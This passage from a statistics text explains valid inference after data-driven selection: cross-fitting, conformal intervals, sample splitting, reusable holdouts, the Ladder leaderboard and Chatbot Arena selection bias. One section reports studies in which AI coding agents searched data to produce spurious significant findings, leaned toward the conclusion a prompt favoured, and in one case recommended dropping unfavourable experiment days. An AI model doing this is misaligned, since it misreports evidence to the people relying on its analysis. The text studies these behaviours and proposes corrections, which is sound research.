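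Separate data are still necessary, because a network that has fitted the noise in an observation leaves a misleading residual for it. Cross-fitting provides them without giving up half the sample. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, trains both networks on four, computes residuals for the fifth, and repeats this until every observation has residuals from networks that were not trained on it. The analyst then estimates the slope from all the observations, so the interval is not √2 times wider, as it would be with half the sample. The parts can be pooled because θ is the same in each of them. After variable selection, different parts might lead to different submodels and therefore different targets.

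The guarantee holds in large samples if the networks' errors shrink fast enough, typically faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The analyst cannot verify this from the data without assumptions about the functions the networks estimate. The analyst must also name D and Y in advance. Choosing between networks by how well they predict is usually harmless, but choosing the one that gives the most significant estimate of θ reintroduces selection bias. θ is a causal effect only if X includes everything that influences both D and Y.

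### Intervals for the next outcome

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but its interval is for the outcome of a new case. The analyst trains a network on one part of the data and computes its absolute errors on, for example, 99 held-out cases. If the new case comes from the same population, its absolute error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. The network's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest held-out error therefore contains the new outcome with probability at least 95%, however badly the network fits.

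This coverage is an average over new cases and can be lower for some kinds of case. The interval also does not shrink to zero width with more data. If the noise is normal, a 95% interval must be 3.92 noise standard deviations wide even when the network is perfect. The interval therefore cannot replace a confidence interval for a slope, a treatment effect or the true mean.

### Searches that nobody can describe

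In much research, each step depends on the last, and no one could list the possible analyses in advance. For example, medical researchers who use patient records to imitate a clinical trial typically revise the protocol after seeing what the records can support. Stensrud (2026), in *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, recommends exploring one part of the data freely and running the final protocol on the rest, just as drug developers run pilot studies before a phase 3 trial.

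Coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own analysis code, have made such searches easy. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of data sets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on fresh data without effects, they found significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The tests themselves were sound, and nearly all the false findings came from choosing each test using the same data it was run on. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this did not help, because the data had also determined which tests they ran.

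How strongly agents search for a desired answer depends on the model and the request, so an analyst can't safely assume that a given agent does not choose its analysis based on the results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing views on immigration and the same survey data, and the agents tended to reach opposing conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling two agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis changed their estimates little. But *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that in some sessions an agent recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings from an experiment.

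Gunsilius and colleagues propose an alternative to splitting that relies on an agent's ability, unlike a person's, to start over with no memory of the data. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples and measure how often it chooses the same analysis, both overall and in the subsamples where that analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally. They then multiply the p-value by the second frequency divided by the first. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, this ratio was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

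In the simulated trials without effects, the corrected test raised false alarms 5.1% of the time. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of data sets, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. A planned test on half the participants would have had power of about 51% and 86% for these two effects, so replaying the agent gained little over an even split in which the agent had chosen the employment outcome.

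Unlike splitting, replaying also requires the agent to select in much the same way on small subsamples as on the full data, and to choose the same analysis often enough to count. In 19 of the 99 data sets without effects, none of the 640 reruns chose the same analysis. The correction also does not cover a researcher who reads the agent's results and changes the instructions. Splitting covers this case, and it remains the one method that works for any mixture of human and automated search, as long as the observations are independent.

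The inference half must stay unused until the search is over. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that keeps the validation data file physically inaccessible while an AI system optimises its model. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that held-out data become part of the search if anyone repeatedly consults them and revises the method in response.

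## Choosing among trained models by test score

Machine learning developers often train many networks, score them all on one test set and report the best score. That score is biased upward because selecting the highest one favors networks whose scores were raised by chance. Simultaneous inference works well here, although it gave uselessly wide intervals for a network's learned features.

The target is the accuracy of a trained model f, meaning the probability that it classifies a new case correctly. The estimate is the share of n test items that it gets right:

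$$A(f)=P\big(f(X)=Y\big),\qquad \hat A(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{f(X_i)=Y_i\}.$$

A trained network's accuracy $A$ has one true value even if its weights do not. If nobody used the test items in training, the estimate of $A$ is an average of $n$ independent yes-or-no results, with standard error $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$ however many weights the network has. The universe of models is a finite list, so a Bonferroni correction gives 95% intervals with a multiplier of 3.02 for 20 models and only 5.45 for a million, regardless of $n$. A larger test set therefore narrows the intervals, which was not true for learned features.

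### Twenty equally good models

Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 80% and scores them on 1,000 test items. Each score has a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 82.4%.

As with the largest of 100 estimates earlier, only upward errors matter, so the ordinary 95% interval around the highest of the 20 scores has coverage of 0.975^20, or about 60%. A Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02 and the half-width from 2.5 to 3.8 points. For a score of 82.4%, the interval widens from 79.9–84.9% to 78.6–86.2%.

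The developer could instead choose the model on 500 items and compute an ordinary interval from the other 500. That interval has a half-width of 3.5 points, slightly less than Bonferroni's, but the choice of model is less reliable.

### Why correlated errors help

Real models tend to fail on the same items. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of two models.

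If a test set happens to contain many easy items, all the scores rise together. Only the part of the error that differs between models affects which one scores highest, and that part shrinks as the correlation rises. The table shows the effect in the 20-model example, with the same correlation between every pair of models.

| Correlation between models' errors | Average score of the best | Coverage of its ordinary interval | Multiplier needed | Half-width |
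|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 60% | 3.02 | 3.8 points |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 82% | 2.85 | 3.6 points |
| 0.9 | 80.7% | 92% | 2.48 | 3.1 points |

The Bonferroni critical value is 3.02 in every row because it does not depend on the correlation. The bootstrap of the maximum, described earlier for regression, accounts for the correlation if the developer resamples whole test items, which keeps all the models' results on an item together. No model has to be refitted, unlike in regression.

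Similarity between models also increases the number that one test set can score reliably. The ordinary union bound adds up the separate error probabilities, as Bonferroni does. It allows 257,397 models chosen in advance to be scored on the ImageNet images with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Mania and colleagues' bound uses the similarity between pairs of models and allows about four times as many. For 20 models from an automated search for network designs, it allowed about ten times as many as the union bound.

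### Confidence bounds for the chosen model

Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, apply the approach of Berk and colleagues to this problem. They evaluate several promising models on a separate evaluation set, report the one that performs best there, and correct its lower confidence bound for this selection. Textbooks usually recommend choosing one model on validation data and evaluating only that model on the separate set.

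One method gives a lower confidence bound on the winning model's accuracy. It resamples the evaluation cases and computes every model's performance in each resample. Performance can vary more for some models than for others, so the method converts each result to its rank within that model's own bootstrap distribution and keeps the highest rank in each resample. The distribution of these maxima determines how strict the bound must be. The method then finds the bound by bootstrap tilting, which reweights the cases until the winner's accuracy is so low that its observed score would be barely plausible. Tilting fails if the winner classifies every case correctly, because reweighting then changes nothing. The suggested alternative is an exact binomial bound.

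Their simulations used samples of 200 to 600 cases, with a quarter of each held out for evaluation. They trained 100 lasso classifiers with different penalties on the rest, estimated true performance from another 20,000 cases, and repeated each setting 5,000 times. Across all settings, their bounds had the most reliable coverage of the seven methods compared. Coverage was usually above 95%, and slightly conservative in the simpler settings. Evaluating several models also led to better final models, though the advantage shrank as the samples grew.

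They also used data on 698 breast tissue samples, 175 of them for evaluation. The best model classified 96.0% correctly.

| Models evaluated | Lower bound for the winner's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, chosen beforehand | 92.9% |
| Several, by two different rules, with their correction | 92.8% and 92.0% |
| The same, correcting as if the models were independent | 91.3% and 90.7% |

The correction has little effect here because the models were almost interchangeable. Their evaluation accuracies ranged from 95.4% to 96.0%, a difference of one tissue sample. All the experiments used lasso classifiers, but the method requires only each model's predictions, so it would work the same way for neural networks.

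These bounds are for the accuracy of the particular model that the developer trained, whereas cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of models that the same procedure would produce from other training samples. If a developer trains a network from several random seeds and reports the best run, the interval can be valid for that network but of little use for predicting the accuracy of the next run.

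*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) studies users who want to compare models by their whole distribution of performance rather than by an average, and who use the same data to narrow down the candidates and to estimate those distributions.

### When earlier scores shape the next model

The corrections above assume that the list of models was complete before anyone saw a score. In practice, a developer scores a model, changes it in response and scores it again. The universe then includes every model the developer would have built if the earlier scores had been different, as well as the 20 actually scored.

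Mania and colleagues count these possibilities. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so a developer who follows a fixed strategy could reach up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different models in round k. With 1,000 items and 20 rounds, that is about 10⁵⁷. A Bonferroni correction for that many models needs a multiplier of about 16, which gives a half-width of 20 points instead of 3.8. The error bound scales as $\sqrt{k/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for a list fixed in advance.

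A simple attack shows that the faster rate can actually occur. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits k random guesses for a set of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. On average, the guesses kept agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 guesses, the vote scores about 61%, although its true accuracy on new cases is 50%. The best of the 1,000 guesses would score only about 52.6%.

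This attack is deliberate, but ordinary work can have the same effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 attributes, none related to the label. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both data sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the same holdout set was more than 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. This repeats Freedman's experiment with a holdout set, which did not help because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

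### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the analyst learns from the holdout set. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
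3. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus random noise and deduct one from a fixed budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, so they depend little on any single holdout case and the analyst cannot fit a model to the peculiarities of those cases. For independent cases from one population, the theorem guarantees that with probability at least 1 − β, every answer before the budget runs out is within τ of the true value, provided that n is at least of the order of

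$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}.$$

Here m is the number of questions, and it enters only through its logarithm. The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as few of them concern models that overfit the training set.

In the simulation with useless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. When 20 attributes were weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both simulations used a threshold of 0.04 and less noise than the proof requires. With the theorem's own constants, 100 questions, a budget of one and a tolerance of five points at 95% confidence would require about 5.5 million holdout cases. The theorem shows that safe reuse is possible, but the evidence that it works with 10,000 cases comes from the simulations.

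Thresholdout also compares training scores with holdout scores, so it is of little use for a modern network that fits its training data almost perfectly. The gap between the two scores would exceed the threshold for nearly every question, which would use up the budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt studied competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They proposed that the organiser show a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a margin η, and otherwise show the old score again. The organiser would round each new score it shows to a multiple of η.

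Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a contestant can improve by the margin only about 1/η times. The scores shown can therefore follow far fewer paths than $(n+1)^{k-1}$, and a union bound over all of them remains manageable. A small margin makes the displayed scores more precise but allows more paths. With the best compromise, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

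The guarantee applies only to the best score so far, and it holds however the contestant uses the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can achieve a better rate than $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if all the models are fixed in advance.

The bound is loose at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 test items, it allows an error of almost 10 points with 95% confidence. Blum and Hardt therefore tested a practical version, which requires an improvement of one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. The theorem does not cover this version. Under the majority-vote attack, the practical version's scores were off by about as much as expected from the best of k random guesses, while Kaggle's usual leaderboard became badly biased. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the practical version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's,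 with only a few swaps among the top ten.

The guarantee covers a single contestant with one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, the number of test items needed for an error of ε grows like $M\varepsilon^{-3}$. Blum and Hardt propose running one copy of the algorithm per rank instead of per contestant, so that extra accounts bring no advantage.

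### How much harm reuse has done

Researchers have spent years choosing image classifier designs by their scores on the same few benchmarks, but this reuse appears to have done much less damage than the worst case allows. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, following the original procedures closely. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell on the new test sets but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one, so the better models lost less accuracy. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest record of earlier scores to learn from.

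This evidence comes from two benchmarks, and the new images may have been harder for reasons unrelated to reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided both problems by analysing 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores submissions on a public part of the test set during the competition and on a private part afterwards, and in most competitions the split is random. A submission overfitted to the public part would score lower on the private part. The paper found little or no sign of this in most competitions. The results were less clear for the best submissions, but any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

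The exceptions usually had another explanation. In a competition on brain recordings, the organisers divided the data by person, so the two parts came from different people. Other competitions had tiny test sets, such as 400 public and 100 private reviews. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between populations may be a bigger problem than reusing a test set.

Several mechanisms could explain the mild effect. Similar models make similar errors, so their scores differ less by chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Contestants also rarely try to extract the hidden labels. These mechanisms don't guarantee that the effect stays mild, because a developer with enough submissions and a motive could still use the majority-vote attack.

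### Language-model leaderboards

Companies have a strong motive to do well on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each language model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

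How much a company gains from choosing the best of 27 variants depends on how much they really differ. Suppose each receives 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as in chess ratings. The standard error of a score is then about 6 points. If the variants are all equally good, the best score is on average 2.0 standard errors too high, or about 13 points, and its ordinary 95% interval contains the true score only 50% of the time. A model with a true lead of 13 points would win about 52% of the votes, so the gain is small, though it can change the order of closely matched models.

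If the variants' true scores instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best one appears about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a real preference among voters, and a correction for selection removes only the other 4. The 38-point gain is still misleading if users get a different variant, and Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard need not match the one the company sells.

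A company can also raise its model's score by training on Arena data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. More votes would not remove this effect, because the model has become better at the kind of request that Arena users make. A valid confidence interval for its score on those requests may not apply to other uses.

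Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. With three equally good variants instead of 27, the average bias in the best score falls from 2.0 to 0.85 standard errors. Publishing the number of variants would also let readers correct for the selection. For 27 variants fixed in advance, the Bonferroni multiplier is 3.11, so the interval would be only 59% wider than the ordinary one.
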